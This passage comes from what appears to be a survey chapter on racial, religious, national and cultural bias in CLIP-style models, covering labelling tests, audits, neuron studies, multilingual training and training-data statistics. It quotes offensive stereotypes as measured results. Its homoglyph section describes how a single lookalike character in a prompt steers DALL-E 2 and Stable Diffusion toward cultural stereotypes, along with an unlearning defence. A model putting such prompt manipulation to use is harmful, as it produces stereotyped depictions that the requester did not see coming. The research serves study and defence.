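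| Labels | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 16.4 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 10.8 | 19.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Animal | 14.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

Black faces received an animal label 14.4% of the time (confidence interval 12.6% to 16.4%), far more often than any other group. The rate for all faces together was 4.9%. This is the most offensive result in the table because racists have long compared Black people to apes.

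The crime labels followed a different order. White faces had the highest rate, followed closely by Indian faces, and Black faces were fourth. By gender, CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The paper describes the animal result in its text but gives the racial breakdown for crime only in a table, so the White rate is easy to miss.

That rate doesn't establish that CLIP links White faces with crime more closely than Black ones, because each face got only one of the 21 labels, and a face labeled "gorilla" could not also be labeled "criminal". Adding the crime and animal rows gives nearly equal totals of 30.8% for Black faces, 30.4% for White faces and 32.0% for Indian faces. If OpenAI had left out the animal labels, the crime rate for Black faces could have been anywhere from 16.4% to 30.8%, depending on CLIP's second choice for each face it had given an animal label.

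The weak "White" label probably matters too. CLIP labels a face "criminal" when that label scores higher than the labels for race and gender, and the word "White" adds little to a White face's score. East Asian faces match their own racial label strongly, and they almost never got a crime label. Indian faces don't fit this explanation. They also matched their racial label strongly in the markedness study, which used the smaller ViT-B/32, but almost a quarter of them got a crime label here.

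### What the label "child" changed

CLIP gave crime and animal labels most often to young people. It gave one to 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 and 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19. When OpenAI's team added the label "child" and reran the test, these rates fell to 4.3% and 14.7%. The rate for people in their twenties fell only slightly, from 16.3% to 15.0%.

The model itself had not changed. CLIP picks the label with the highest score, so adding a label can reduce the number of faces assigned to each existing label but never increase it. The original list had no harmless label that mentioned youth, so a young child's face matched all the harmless labels poorly, and "animal" or "suspicious person" could be picked with only a mediocre score.

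Whoever writes the labels can raise or lower the rate of harmful classifications without changing the model, so a published rate applies only to a model used with a particular list of labels. Adding the label "child" prevented most of the harmful classifications of children but only about half of those of teenagers, and a developer has to know which group needs a better label before adding one.

### The same test on other models

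Later runs of the test haven't reproduced the high rate of animal labels. Berg and colleagues repeated it on another CLIP model and found rates below 1%. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for assembling image-text training sets, tested two new models. The team trained the first on about 1.4 billion pairs, filtered from a pool of 12.8 billion, after blurring the faces it could detect. For the second, the team filtered the pool differently and added four outside collections whose faces were not blurred. Neither model gave an animal label to more than 0.1% of the faces in any racial group in FairFace. In UTKFace the highest rate was 0.2%, for White faces.

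Crime labels remained common. These are the percentages on FairFace:

| Model | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pool | 4.4 | 24.3 | 8.8 | 14.3 | 23.7 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Pool plus outside data | 18.4 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 20.9 | 35.3 | 30.9 |

The DataComp team tested the crime and animal labels separately, whereas OpenAI put them in a single list. A single list would have changed the crime rates in the table by at most 0.2 points, because so few faces scored higher for an animal label than for their racial label.

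White faces had the highest rate of crime labels with the first model and the lowest with the second, while Southeast Asian faces went from second lowest to highest. This ranking of racial groups evidently changes with the training data in CLIP-style models, and Al Sahili and colleagues found that racial skew also changes with model size.

The rate of harmful labels can change even without retraining. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of the shared space, and the distance between them is called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) repeated OpenAI's test on ViT-B/32, then widened the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 by shifting the embeddings. Harmful labels became less common for every race, and accuracy fell by only 0.0008. Making the gap too small produced more crime labels, and making it too large produced more animal labels. Such a shift contains no information about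 race. It mainly raises or lowers each label's score by about the same amount for all faces, like the constant offset that could move the tie point in the morphing test, so part of any harm rate reflects how high the model scores a label for faces in general.

The near-zero animal rates did not recur in a test with a different list of labels. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the 1,000 ImageNet categories and added only "people" and "face". They tested 26,358 faces cropped from videos of 5,567 participants in seven countries. They counted a result as harmful if most of a model's top five labels came from a list of 20: 18 apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach". On average this happened for 72.9% of the people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. BLIP-2 had lower rates (44.5% and 6.7%) but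 a larger ratio between them.

The ImageNet list inflates all these rates because it consists mostly of objects and animals. A tightly cropped human face has few good matches on it and looks more like a monkey than a teapot. But the list was the same for every face, so it can't by itself explain a 51-point gap between skin tones. Differences in lighting might account for some of the gap. When a list includes labels for people, CLIP usually assigns those and the animal rate drops to almost nothing, but the association with apes may remain in the model.

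### What a forced choice can show

OpenAI's test is a realistic check of what might happen if a shop or police force typed "thief" into a CLIP-based system. It is much weaker evidence of how often CLIP gives people insulting labels in ordinary use. A photo organiser whose labels are "beach", "birthday" and "dog" cannot return "criminal". The test also has no "none of these" option, and it counts a label that scores slightly higher than the others the same as one that scores far higher.

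*Evaluating CLIP* includes a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, in which CLIP matched photographs of members of the US Congress to a list of 300 occupations. The team kept every label whose probability passed a threshold. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "prisoner" and "mobster" began to appear for men, and "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women. When the list contained suitable labels, they scored higher than the stereotypes, but a system that displays low-probability labels would still show the stereotypes. The paper breaks these results down by gender but not by race.

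OpenAI's main test also lacked a comparison word. If CLIP labels a quarter of White faces "criminal", the test can't show whether it would have labelled them "hero" had that been an option. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models*, tried 15 extra words on CLIP and three other models, some insulting ("criminal", "liar"), some flattering ("hero", "genius") and some neutral ("person"). Averaged over CLIP and two of the others, White and Black faces in FairFace had high probabilities for nearly all the words, both flattering and insulting. The chart rescales each model's probabilities to run from 0 to 100, so it shows which groups stand out but not how often the models chose each word.

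Sun and colleagues suggest that the training data overrepresents White and Black people. A racial label that matches the faces poorly would have the same effect, because any extra word could then score higher than the label. Under either explanation, a high rate for "criminal" is weak evidence that CLIP associates those faces specifically with crime, unless flattering and neutral words have lower rates for the same faces.

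### Searching faces with 374 words

Retrieval avoids the competition between labels. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used it for a broad audit in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. Their taxonomy, So-B-IT, sorts 374 words into ten categories, including criminal justice, appearance, occupation and politics. They chose the words by hand from earlier studies of bias and from GPT-3.5's suggestions, of which they kept about 40%. They put each word into a caption such as "a photo of a … person", retrieved the 100 FairFace images closest to the caption, and counted how many showed people from each group.

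To summarise the counts, they used normalised entropy. With *n* groups, and *p*(*g*) standing for group *g*'s share of the 100 images, it is

$$
H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{g} p(g) \ln p(g)
$$

An even split gives a score of 1, and a search that returns only one group gives 0. An uneven split can still score high. If one race out of seven makes up half of the results and the others share the rest equally, the score is 0.82. The score also doesn't show which group dominates.

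The audit covered OpenAI's ViT-B/32, an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, FaceCLIP (trained further on pictures of faces) and DebiasCLIP, which Berg and colleagues had debiased for gender. Racial bias was strongest for words about religion, politics and education. Of the four models, OpenCLIP had the least racial bias but the most gender bias.

For OpenCLIP, Hamidieh and colleagues also list the word in each category that lies closest to each group. The scores are effect sizes like those of the single-category association test, and they compare one group with everyone else.

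| Group | Closest crime and justice word | Closest geography and media word |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | terrorist (1.05) | barbaric (0.32) |
| East Asian | abnormal (0.40) | oriental (1.14) |
| Black | felon (0.37) | ghetto (0.42) |
| White | psychopath (0.32) | sassy (0.52) |
| Latino | gang-related (0.20) | immigrant (0.28) |

The effect for "terrorist" is more than twice as large as any other in its column, and a search for the word returns mostly Middle Eastern men. The smaller numbers may not reflect a real association, because each entry is the highest score among many words, so every group gets a "closest" word even if none is close. The top political word for Black faces, "populist", has a score of −0.07, which means that it lies slightly further from Black faces than from the rest.

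The link between "felon" and Black faces comes from search results, while in OpenAI's test, which had the model choose between labels, White faces got the most crime labels. Both findings can be true because the methods and the models were different. Hamidieh and colleagues cite OpenAI's test but don't mention its result for White faces.

DebiasCLIP had the most racial bias of the four models, and the researchers conclude that debiasing for gender can make racial bias worse. But they compared DebiasCLIP, a ViT-B/16, with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so the extra racial bias may have been there before debiasing. Testing the original ViT-B/16 would have shown whether it was.

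### First impressions of character

People judge strangers' characters from their faces within moments, and they tend to agree with one another even when they are wrong. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested how closely CLIP-style models reproduce these judgements. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated by at least 30 online participants on 34 attributes, from hair colour to trustworthiness. They scored each face by subtracting its similarity to one description ("someone who is shy") from its similarity to the opposite one ("someone who is outgoing"), then correlated the models' ranking of the faces with the human ranking.

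The study covered 43 models. The table gives average correlations for 27 of them, nine for each training set size. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking as the human raters.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
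| Asian | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Black | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The models' scores match human ratings well for visible traits but only loosely for character. A high correlation for "trustworthy" would mean that a model had learned the same prejudice about faces as the raters, not that it could spot honest people.

Wolfe and colleagues write that humanlike impressions of invisible traits such as trustworthiness and sexuality emerge only with the largest dataset. This fits the trustworthiness results, but the correlation for "gay" was already 0.30 with the smallest dataset, and "smart" stopped improving at 400 million pairs. The number of parameters had no detectable effect.

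The researchers also found that models match human judgments most closely on the attributes on which people agree with each other, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 depending on the family of models. They infer that CLIP learns a bias more readily when more of a society shares it. Part of this link may be statistical, because disagreement among raters makes their average noisy, which limits how strongly any model can correlate with it.

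The zero for "White" fits the earlier evidence of a default group. For that attribute, the team subtracted the similarity to "a photo of someone". If "White" adds almost nothing to a text, the subtraction leaves little except noise.

These correlations compare models with people, but they don't isolate the effect of race on a judgement. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* does this with CausalFace. Its makers generated 100 starting faces and turned each into six versions, Asian, Black and White, male and female, that were otherwise as alike as possible. They then varied age, smile, lighting and pose one at a time, which gave 18,000 images. The researchers scored the faces against words that psychologists use to describe how people judge each other, such as words for warmth and competence, and subtracted each face's similarity to a neutral text:

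$$
\Delta = \cos(v, e_{\text{trait}}) - \cos(v, e_{\text{neutral}})
$$

Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The scores changed most when the starting face was swapped while race, gender and everything else were held constant. An audit of ordinary photographs could therefore mistake a difference in smiling or lighting for racial bias, or miss a real bias because of the added noise.

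Frowning Black women had the lowest scores of the six groups on seven of the eight dimensions. One of those seven covers negative traits such as dishonesty, so the low scores don't simply reflect hostility. A frowning face that happened to match the neutral text well would score low on every trait, good or bad. As Black women smiled, their scores for warmth and competence rose more steeply than any other group's, and those with the broadest smiles had the highest competence scores of all.

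The age patterns that set Black women apart in CausalFace did not appear in FairFace or UTKFace. The researchers attribute this to uncontrolled expression, lighting and pose in the real photographs, which is plausible given how much these affected the scores. The patterns could also be specific to generated faces, or to the one CLIP model tested. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) uses a design that could help separate these explanations. The researchers edit real photographs, changing only the facial features related to race and gender and leaving the clothes and background unchanged.

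## Nationality, religion, language and everyday culture

Most of the tests described so far used photographs of faces, but CLIP also links the clothes, buildings, food and writing in pictures with countries and religions. It can harm a culture by associating it with ideas such as terrorism or poverty, or by failing to recognise its landmarks and ordinary household objects. Researchers have measured these two harms with different pictures and different scores, so much less is known about how one affects the other than about each one separately.

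### Neurons for regions and religions

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) describes what single neurons in CLIP's image encoder respond to. A neuron here is one of the numbers the network computes from a picture, and a high number means a strong response. The team studied the last convolutional layer of four ResNet versions of CLIP, mainly RN50x4.

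The researchers used three kinds of evidence to work out what a neuron detects. They found the pictures in a dataset that gave it the highest values, and they turned English words into pictures and recorded which words gave high values. They also used feature visualisation, which changes the pixels of an image in small steps that each raise the neuron's value, until the image shows an exaggerated version of whatever the neuron detects. They then named the neuron based on the results. In a sample of 50 neurons, they could interpret 76%, 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

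About 4% of the neurons in RN50x4 respond to a region of the world. Such a neuron may respond to the names of the region's cities, its architecture, clothing, wildlife and script, the faces of its most common ethnic group, and its place on an unlabelled world map. Only about 4% of these regional neurons respond to Africa, which has roughly 15% of the world's population.

The team examined one of the African neurons by labelling over 400 pictures without knowing how strongly each one activated it. Flags and country names produced the strongest responses. Medium responses, which are much more common, came mostly from pictures of people of African descent. A portrait can therefore activate a neuron for a place through the person's appearance alone. Researchers' names for neurons are only approximate. The article calls this one an East Africa neuron, but the country name it responded to most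 strongly was Ghana, which is in West Africa.

Another neuron responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check whether the link extended beyond this neuron, Goh and colleagues compared the whole layer's activations for pictures of different words, after subtracting the average activation over 10,000 English words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that doesn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, but only because both pictures show black letters on a white background.

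In its summary of the work, OpenAI also mentions an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The second neuron is consistent with an OpenAI test in which CLIP gave animal labels to Black faces, although that test used a different network, ViT-L/14.

A neuron like this shows that CLIP stores two ideas together, but not how often the link changes a label or a search result. Failing to find a neuron for a concept doesn't prove that CLIP lacks the concept. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's team found no San Francisco neuron.

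### Religions and nationalities in MMBias

In *Multi-Modal Bias*, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) measured associations with religion and nationality in CLIP's embeddings. Their dataset, MMBias, covers 14 groups: five religions (Islam, Christianity, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism), four nationalities (American, Arab, Chinese and Mexican, though "Arab" covers many countries), people with a physical disability, a mental disability or no disability, and homosexual and heterosexual people. For each group, they searched Flickr with 10 to 12 keywords, had annotators remove unsuitable pictures, and kept 250. The dataset also includes about 350 English phrases alongside the 3,500 images.

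They ran the two-target association test on ViT-B/32 in three ways. The first compared each group's images with 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant words. The second used only text, comparing phrases about the groups with those words. The third used only images, comparing the groups' pictures with pleasant pictures (babies, butterflies) and unpleasant ones (injury, prison). A positive score in the table means the first group is closer to the unpleasant side.

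| Groups compared | Images with words | Text encoder | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim vs Christian | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Jewish vs Christian | 1.69 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| Muslim vs Hindu | 1.65 | 0.64 | 1.49 |
| Hindu vs Buddhist | −0.52 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Arab vs American | 1.28 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Mexican vs American | 1.13 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| Chinese vs American | 0.89 | 1.30 | 1.20 |

These scores are very high, because the test has a ceiling. Suppose that two equally large groups have average scores that differ by *D*, and that the scores within each group have a standard deviation of *s*. The effect size is then

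$$
d = \frac{D}{\sqrt{s^2 + D^2/4}}
$$

which can never exceed 2, however far apart the groups are. A *d* of 1.72 means that *D* is about 3.4 times *s*. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random picture from the Muslim set would lie closer to the unpleasant words than a random picture from the Christian set about 99% of the time.

Part of that separation may come from what the pictures show. Unlike CausalFace's faces, MMBias's images aren't matched for scene, lighting or expression. If a search for one religion returns more pictures of poor streets or protests, those pictures will lie closer to unpleasant words regardless of what CLIP has learned about the religion. The text encoder's scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on images. For the three comparisons with Americans, the text scores are even higher than the image encoder's, so the national stereotypes can't come only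 from the choice of photographs. But the text scores rest on about 20 phrases per group, collected with the help of a related-words website, and a few loaded phrases could raise them.

Janghorbani and de Melo also list the 15 words closest to each group's images. For Islam, "impoverished" and "terrorist" come first. The top three for Mexicans are "undocumented", "greed" and "illegal", while "saint" and "saintly" lead the Christian list. Some other words tell us little about any particular group. "Unjust", for example, is on the list for all nine religious and national groups, including Christians and Americans, so it probably scores too high with pictures of people in general.

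The printed scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. If so, Islam's cosine is 0.220 with "terrorist" and 0.209 with "compassionate". At CLIP's usual scale, that gap gives odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of "terrorist". The So-B-IT audit found a similar association using a different model and different pictures, with OpenCLIP strongly linking "terrorist" to Middle Eastern faces.

The same test showed bias against people with disabilities and gay people. The scores with words were 1.48 for mental disability and 1.25 for physical disability, both compared with no disability, and 1.67 for homosexual compared with heterosexual people. The ranking of religions is less clear. Janghorbani and de Melo name Christianity and Buddhism as the most favoured, but in their results Hindu images lie closer to pleasant words than Buddhist images do.

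### One character from another script

Changing a single letter in a prompt can also make CLIP's text encoder associate the prompt with a particular culture. The Latin "o", the Greek omicron and the Cyrillic "о" are homoglyphs, meaning that they look almost the same on a screen but computers store them as different characters. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) put homoglyphs into prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, two image generators that use a CLIP text encoder.

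Replacing one letter in a prompt with a similar-looking character from another script can change the culture DALL-E 2 depicts, even though the prompt means the same to a human reader. With the prompt "A photo of an actress", DALL-E 2 drew women of various backgrounds. When the "o" in "of" was replaced with a Korean, Oriya (Indian) or Arabic character, it drew women with the facial features, clothing and jewellery stereotypically associated with the corresponding culture. Replacing the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek alpha produced Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures resembled Athens.

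To measure the shift in Stable Diffusion, the team wrote 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects, and generated pictures from the same random starting point with and without a foreign character in the prompt. They used an OpenCLIP model to compare each picture with a version of the prompt that named the culture, such as "Greek", and calculated the percentage increase in cosine similarity. All five characters tested had an effect. The Greek one mainly changed buildings, and the Korean and African ones had a strong effect on people. Because OpenCLIP is itself a CLIP-style model, the measure shows how closely a picture matches what that model associates with a culture, which may be a stereotype too.

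The researchers traced the effect to the text encoder by working directly with its embeddings. Characters from the same script formed clusters there. Subtracting the embedding of a Latin character from that of a Korean one gives a vector that the team calls a cultural direction, which they added to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt:

$$
\delta = E(\text{Korean character}) - E(\text{Latin character}), \qquad e' = E(\text{prompt}) + \delta
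$$

Here *E* is the text encoder and *e*′ is the vector that goes to the image generator. The resulting pictures shifted towards Korean culture even though the prompt contained only Latin letters, so a change in the text embedding is enough to cause the effect. The generator can also influence the result. The character "ọ", which belongs to both the Vietnamese alphabet and an alphabet for African languages, produced Vietnamese imagery in DALL-E 2 and African imagery in Stable Diffusion.

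A likely reason is that CLIP learned mostly from English captions, in which Korean or Arabic characters are rare and usually accompany pictures from places where people use them. A Korean character would then work much like the adjective "Korean". Goh and colleagues found something similar in the image encoder. CLIP could recognise Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing in a picture and activate the matching regional neurons, but they found no case where it responded to what the words meant.

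An association test on the text encoder of CLIP's ViT-L/14 supports this explanation. The encoder associated characters from five scripts with words for the matching cultures, with effect sizes from 1.07 (African) to 1.86 (Cyrillic). In M-CLIP, whose text encoder was trained on about a hundred languages, the effect sizes ranged from −0.46 to 0.40 and none was statistically significant. Struppek and colleagues infer that multilingual training could prevent the problem, though they did not test this by generating pictures with M-CLIP.

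They tested another remedy, which they call homoglyph unlearning. They trained a copy of the text encoder for 500 steps to give a prompt containing a foreign lookalike character the same embedding that the original encoder gives the all-Latin prompt. A second term in the loss kept the embeddings of ordinary prompts close to their original values. This removed nearly all of the effect for the five characters and barely changed a standard measure of image quality (from 17.05 to 17.22, where lower is better). But the training only breaks the link between those characters and a culture, so it doesn't change what the generator draws when a user types "Korean" or "Arab".

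### What English-only captions leave out

*American == White* found that CLIP associates national identity with race. The training data for CLIP and many of its successors also included only English captions. This language filter can affect even pictures with no people in them, because it removes many photographs of places where people don't write in English.

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured this by training SigLIP models of the same size on three versions of Google's WebLI data. The first had only English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third had the same images as the second with every caption translated into English. Each model saw 10 billion image-text pairs, and the team trained three models on each version to see how much results varied by chance.

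They tested the models on photographs from many countries. Dollar Street shows household items such as stoves and toothbrushes in 63 countries, and gives each home's monthly income. GeoDE contains 61,940 crowdsourced pictures of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. The landmark test has 1,542 pictures of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
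|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, caption to image | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of pictures from a few Western countries. A developer who looked only at those two would choose the English-only model, which is the worst of the three on all the global tests. That model also mislabelled landmarks, such as Tehran's Milad Tower, which it labelled as the CN Tower in Toronto.

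Without translation, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE are too small to distinguish from chance. One reason may be that the test labels are in English, which puts a model trained on many languages at a disadvantage. To remove the effect of labels, Pouget and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image features to predict which country a GeoDE picture came from, using 10 examples per country. Accuracy was 16.4% with the English-only model and about 26% with either of the others. The English filter therefore weakens the image encoder as well as the text encoder.

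Accuracy on Dollar Street also differed widely by income. The English-only model correctly labelled 29.9% of the pictures from homes with at most $200 a month and 62.4% of those from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was still 27.4 points, so language accounts for only a small part of the problem. ImageNet's labels may account for some of the rest, because the researchers had to match Dollar Street's items to ImageNet categories, and a cooking fire is a poor match for "stove".

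*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), by Thao Nguyen and colleagues, supports the main finding with a different dataset and CLIP's own training method. The researchers translated the captions of a DataComp pool into English, trained a model on the best 30% of the pairs, and compared it with one trained on the best 30% of the untranslated pool. Translation raised accuracy on GeoDE in every region, most of all in Africa, and raised the average over 38 tasks by 1.5 percentage points.

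Developers can also combine the two kinds of data. When Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated global data for five-sixths of the time and then on English data, it matched the English-only score on ImageNet (70.3%) and did slightly better on landmarks (45.9%). Models trained in the reverse order reached up to 49.8% on landmarks, as high as the fully global model, but scored lower on ImageNet, at about 68%. Despite the landmark result, the researchers say that the reverse order doesn't close the gap in cultural performance.

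### Multilingual models since 2025

Google followed the advice in *No Filter* when it built SigLIP 2, which takes 90% of its training pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with the original SigLIP and with mSigLIP, an earlier version trained on multilingual data. In the table, L is a large model and So400m a larger one, and every model divides an image into 256 patches.

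| Model | Dollar Street | Landmarks | GeoDE | Income gap | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, L | 52.1 | 56.7 | 93.6 | 32.0 | 35.5 |
| SigLIP 2, L | 55.2 | 64.5 | 94.9 | 31.1 | 7.3 |
| SigLIP, So400m | 55.1 | 74.1 | 94.7 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| SigLIP 2, So400m | 55.4 | 65.6 | 94.8 | 29.7 | 7.4 |
| mSigLIP, So400m | 54.2 | 57.5 | 94.3 | 31.6 | 37.3 |

The income gap is the largest difference in Dollar Street accuracy between income groups. Gender bias measures how strongly the model favors one gender when matching a random object, such as a car, with "men" or "women". A score of 35.5 means it chose the favored gender 85.5% of the time instead of 50%.

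SigLIP 2 recognises more than SigLIP at the L size, but at the So400m size it is almost level on household objects and 8.5 points worse on landmarks. The income gap shrank by less than a point at both sizes. Tschannen and colleagues changed several parts of the training at once, including the loss, so the comparison can't show how much of any gain came from the non-English data. The mSigLIP results are further evidence that a multilingual model is not necessarily culturally broad. It was the best of the So400m models at retrieving images across 36 languages, but the worst on all three recognition tests in the table.

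Pouget and colleagues had already found that the retrieval test, Crossmodal-3600, is a poor measure of cultural knowledge. Their three kinds of model did not differ significantly on it when the captions were in English. Many of its pictures from outside the West appear to have been taken by tourists, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars.

In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the language filter altogether. Their method matches each caption against a list of concepts in the caption's language, drawn from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet. It keeps every image-caption pair that matches a rare concept. For a common concept that occurs *n* times, it selects each matching pair with probability *t*/*n*, where *t* is a threshold set separately for each language. A single threshold for all languages would be too high for those with few captions, and common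 concepts would crowd out the rare ones.

Chuang and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3% in their largest model, ViT-H/14, by adding data from the rest of the world, so the trade-off in *No Filter* is avoidable. In that paper, Pouget and colleagues gave all their small models the same number of training pairs, so each non-English pair replaced an English one. Chuang and colleagues instead increased training in proportion to the added data. English accuracy still fell in their ViT-L/14, the largest size OpenAI used for CLIP, and rose only in ViT-H/14. Chuang's team also reports better recognition of places and of things specific to a region.

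Other projects teach a model particular cultural knowledge after its main training. CultureCLIP (2025) fine-tunes CLIP on synthetic pictures and captions to teach it to tell apart concepts that look alike but have different cultural meanings. WAON (2025) is a large set of Japanese image-text pairs for adapting CLIP-style models to one culture. Synthetic pictures are risky because an image generator may draw a culture as a stereotype, as one did in the homoglyph study, and CLIP would then learn the stereotype as correct.

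### Whether better recognition means more stereotyping

Better recognition may make stereotyping worse, because a model that recognises more places can apply the associations in its training captions to more pictures. The models trained on global data were much better at telling which country a photograph came from, and in CLIP the same regional neurons respond to flags, buildings and faces. If the captions connect the Middle East with crime, as some web captions do, a model that recognises Middle Eastern streets and clothing more reliably could also make that connection more often.

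Global data also changes the captions. People who live in a place write about its kitchens, weddings and shops, while English captions about it may come more often from news reports and visitors. Native-language captions could therefore weaken a stereotype by giving the model many ordinary associations with the same scenes. The M-CLIP result is consistent with this, although it concerns single characters rather than pictures of people.

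The SigLIP results come closest to a direct test, but they cover gender, not religion or nationality. The multilingual mSigLIP was slightly more biased than the English SigLIP of similar size (37.3 against 33.3), so adding languages did not remove the stereotype. In SigLIP 2, gender bias fell to about 7, most likely because Google also filtered the training data to weaken links between gender and other ideas. At the L size, recognition also improved. A developer can evidently reduce stereotyping without making recognition worse, but needs to measure the two separately.

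Removing stereotypes could also damage recognition. A model has to associate images with nations and religions to label a hanbok as Korean clothing or a building as a mosque. Erasing everything related to Islam from the embeddings would lower the bias measured on MMBias, but it would also make mosques harder to find. A debiasing method would have to break the link between "Muslim" and "terrorist" while keeping the one between "Muslim" and "mosque". Struppek and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own work, since a user might deliberately add a character from their own script to get pictures that aren't Western by default.

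Pouget and colleagues left the relationship between cultural coverage and social bias for later work. Their three sets of models would suit such a study because they differ only in their training captions and images. Running MMBias on them would show whether the models with broader cultural coverage also associate some groups more strongly with negative concepts.

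## What the training data says about race, and what changing it does

If CLIP learns its racial associations from captions, those associations should be visible in the captions, and training on different captions should change them. Researchers have tested the first prediction by counting which people appear with which words in a public training set. They have tested the second mostly by comparing existing models, because training a new one is expensive. The most thorough retraining experiments balanced the data by gender, so the evidence on race is less direct.

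### From word counts to distances

The cosines that minimise CLIP's loss depend on how often images and texts occur together. For a sufficiently flexible model trained in large batches, the loss is lowest when every image *v* and text *t* satisfy

$$
\frac{\cos(v,t)}{\tau} = \ln\frac{p(v,t)}{p(v)\,p(t)} + \text{constant}
$$

Here *p*(*v*,*t*) is the probability that the image and the text occur as a pair, and *p*(*v*)*p*(*t*) is what that probability would be if the captions were shuffled at random. The logarithm of their ratio, called pointwise mutual information, is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance.

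The effect depends on the ratio between caption rates, not the raw count. Suppose 1% of all captions mention crime, but 3% of the captions beside photographs of one group do. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is 1.1. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, this raises the cosine between those photographs and crime captions by 0.011, which triples the odds of a crime label over a competing one.

A real model only approximates this solution. It represents each image with a few hundred numbers, so pictures that look alike get similar embeddings. A new portrait therefore takes on the associations of the training pictures it resembles, even if no caption names a race.

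### Who appears in LAION-400M, and beside which words

OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so the best evidence comes from LAION-400M. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* recovered 375.7 million of that dataset's pairs and ran a person detector over the images. It then discarded people who appeared too small to judge, leaving 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

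To label perceived race, the researchers searched the captions for country names and other terms related to seven groups. Three vision-language models then labelled a million of the matching images for each group, and the researchers kept only the people on whom all three models agreed. They fine-tuned a SigLIP model on 25,000 examples of each group and 25,000 unclear cases, then used it to label everyone in the dataset.

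Two annotators checked 648 of the images. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.654 between the two annotators and averaged 0.638 between the annotators and the classifier. The classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, but their own agreement was only moderate. The annotators disagreed most about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

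The classifier labeled about 28% of the people detected as White, roughly four times as many as it labeled Black, the next most common racial label. It marked more than half of the people as unclear, so White people made up over 56% of those with a racial label.

The researchers then compared each group's share of the images paired with 63 crime-related words, expanded from the So-B-IT list, with its share of the whole dataset. The right-hand column below applies the formula above at a scale of 100. The result is only a rough guide to the effect on a model, because the calculation treats all 63 words as one text.

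| Group | Change in share beside crime words | Estimated shift in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | +0.011 |
| Black | +51% | +0.004 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | +0.002 |
| Latino | +19% | +0.002 |
| South Asian | +13% | +0.001 |
| White | −22% | −0.002 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.002 |

These figures are relative. About twice as many crime captions accompany images of White people as images of Black people, because the dataset contains far more White people. But the training loss depends on the relative rates, so a model would learn to place Black and Middle Eastern faces closer to crime words.

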